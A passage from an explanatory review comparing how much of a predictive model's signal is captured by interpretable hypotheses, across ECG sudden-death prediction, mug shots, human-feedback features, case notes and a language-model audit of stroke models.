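Movva and colleagues checked the descriptions. For each feature, a language model given only the description judged which answer in a pair showed the feature more, and they kept the description if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's activations. With 300 pairs per feature and a Bonferroni correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, so a description could pass while capturing only about 3% of a feature's variation. A comparison with people's own explanations is more reassuring.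 In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones.

### From a whole heart trace to one missing dip

A share also depends on how much of the input the researcher counts as the hypothesis. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict sudden cardiac death within a year from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity through twelve channels called leads. As in the mug-shot study, they altered traces to raise the predicted risk. This tended to remove the S-wave, a dip that normally follows the main spike of a heartbeat, from lead aVL.

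A journal referee asked how much of the network's performance comes from lead aVL. In the published peer-review file, Obermeyer and colleagues answer with AUCs and death rates instead of a share. They tested a new network given only that lead, and two simple measures of the shape they had noticed in it. The shares below are calculated from their figures, with an AUC of 0.5 and the overall death rate of 0.52% as the baselines.

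| What the prediction uses | AUC | Share by AUC | Death rate in the riskiest 1.8% | Share by death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve leads | 0.837 | 100% | 6.1% | 100% |
| The whole trace from lead aVL | 0.79 | 86% | 3.0% | 44% |
| First measure of the shape in aVL | 0.58 | 24% | 1.4% | 16% |
| Second measure of the shape in aVL | 0.58 | 24% | 1.6% | 19% |

Someone could therefore attribute 86% of the signal to lead aVL, although the shape people can see and describe in it accounts for about a quarter. Each of the twelve leads yields a share of 83% to 95% by itself, and the twelve shares add up to almost 1,100% because the leads carry mostly the same information.

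The choice of scale affects the share here too. A single lead ranks patients almost as well as all twelve, but is much worse at picking out the few at highest risk. For the visible shape, switching to R-squared lowers the share from 24% to about 4%.

A low share is not a failure here, because Obermeyer and colleagues present the shape as a clue to what goes wrong in the heart, not as a strong predictor, and they call the two measures simple proxies for it. If the measures are uncorrelated, their combined share would be about 33%. These figures come from the version the referees saw. Obermeyer and colleagues planned to retrain the network on more data and test it on a locked set before publication, and Scientific American reports a death rate of 7% for the published study's high-risk group, so the final shares may differ slightly.

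### When every input already has a name

The highest published figure, about 98%, comes from the audit of stroke models. Its target is the predictor's own output, as it was for the mug-shot study's 27%. Liu and Yang trained eight models on patients from the International Stroke Trial to predict death, or death or dependency. They also made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a reversed effect of age. GPT-6 Astra queried each model with invented patients, then wrote a formula for it. On the inputs of 7,686 later patients, the formulas' average R-squared was 0.976.

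Most of this success comes from the kind of data involved. The models use only 25 inputs, such as age, drowsiness and blood pressure, and all of them already have names. Unlike with mug shots, where the hard part is finding out what to measure, the only task is to work out how the model combines known measurements. An ordinary regression does this almost as well as the language model. A formula that Liu and Yang fitted with 42 terms reached 0.959. The language model's formulas were typically about three times as long, but this added less than two percentage points.

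The type of model also matters. The formulas' average R-squared was 0.995 for logistic regressions and 0.941 for neural networks. But the original logistic regressions predicted patients' outcomes at least as well as the neural networks, with AUCs of 0.794 against 0.791 and 0.789. Whatever the networks had learned beyond the regressions did not improve their predictions, so the part the formulas missed was probably mostly noise.

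Reproducing a model is also different from learning about patients. In the flawed copies, for example, a formula gets credit for reproducing the planted error. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships it found in the eight clean models, but only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. After Liu and Yang removed the relationships that failed a check on the training data, 33% of the rest held, about the same as the 30% of relationships found by an automatic search that used no language model.

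### The published figures side by side

| Material | Published share | Target | Baseline | Ceiling | Scale | Tested on | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces | None (24% calculated) | Sudden death within a year | Guessing | Full network | AUC | 89,414 held-out traces | Formula applied to the trace |
| Mug shots | 27% | Network's output | Average output | The output itself | R-squared | 9,604 held-out photographs | Mostly online workers |
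| Inflation survey | 51% | Expected inflation | Ten known covariates | Hand-coded features | R-squared | 589 held-out answers | Not stated in the lecture |
| Human feedback | 67% | People's choices | Guessing | Reward model | AUC | Pairs from seven data sets | No one (feature activations) |
| Human feedback | 84% | People's choices | Guessing | Embedding-based predictor | AUC | Pairs from seven data sets | No one (feature activations) |
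| Case notes | 84% | Decision to open a case | Guessing | Embedding-based predictor | AUC | Held-out notes | Not stated in the lecture |
| Econometrics abstracts | 93% | Match with a researcher's interests | Most common class | Language model's classification | Accuracy | 100 held-out abstracts | A human |
| Stroke models | 98% | Models' output | Average output | The output itself | R-squared on log-odds | 7,686 later patients | Formula applied to recorded inputs |

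No two materials in the table have the same combination of choices. Where the target is a yes-or-no outcome, it is possible to put the shares on common scales, at least roughly:

| Hypotheses | Share by AUC | Share by R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Heart traces, one measure of the shape | 24% | 4% |
| Mug shots, the two new features | 42% | 18% |
| Human feedback, reward model as ceiling | 67% | 45% |
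| Mug shots, all named variables | 79% | 66% |
| Case notes, five themes | 84% | 70% |
| Abstracts, five themes | 91% | 91% |

The figures for the abstracts come from the final yes-or-no labels, so the two scales agree. The inflation survey is missing because AUC does not apply to a numerical outcome, and the stroke models are missing because Liu and Yang measured agreement with the models instead of with patients' outcomes.

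Even when all the shares are expressed as R-squared, they range from 4% to 91%, mostly because the rows cover such different things, from one measure of a single dip to decades of research on faces. The mug shots appear twice, with shares of 18% and 66%, even though both rows use the same photographs, network and judges.

It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the face and text results comes from the material itself. The five case-note themes reach about 70% in R-squared and the two new facial features reach 18%, but the 70% could fall to about 42% if a stronger model set the ceiling. A longer list of features could raise the 18%. Grooming and heavy-facedness account for about nine points each, so three more uncorrelated features of the same strength would bring the total to 45%. Later features would probably be weaker, and a better network would lower the mug-shot share too.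 Still, the number of hypotheses and the choice of ceiling could explain most of the difference.

Case notes are probably easier to explain than faces. The investigator who writes the notes also decides whether to open the case, so the notes probably contain many of the reasons for the decision, whereas judges have no influence on what a mug shot shows. Noise in the workers' ratings also lowers the mug-shot share. But no published study has changed only the material and held the other choices constant.

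### Comparisons that need more numbers

Without the AUCs behind the 84%, readers cannot calculate how much the case-note themes add to the agency's structured records. Baron and co-authors held the risk from those records constant when they searched for themes, but the 84% is measured against random guessing. If the records alone provided half of the predictor's gain over guessing, and adding them to the themes and to the predictor changed neither AUC, then using the records as the baseline would double the share the themes leave unexplained, from 16% to 32%. Readers also cannot tell whether the signal that the themes mostly explain is strong or weak.

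The 84% measures how well the themes predict decisions to open a case, not what distinguishes the best investigators, which was the question that motivated the study. High-performing investigators were 10.1 percentage points more likely to record corroborated evidence of adequate care, and 7.3 points more likely to record ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse. Neither figure gives the share of the performance gap that the themes explain.

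To compare the human-feedback features with the case-note themes, someone would have to score the 32 descriptions on new pairs of answers and recalculate the AUC. Comparing the mug shots with the stroke models would require putting both results on the same scale, either probabilities or log-odds. The outcomes in the inflation survey and the case notes are too different for a common scale, but the two studies could use matching baselines if Baron and co-authors added the structured records to their baseline.
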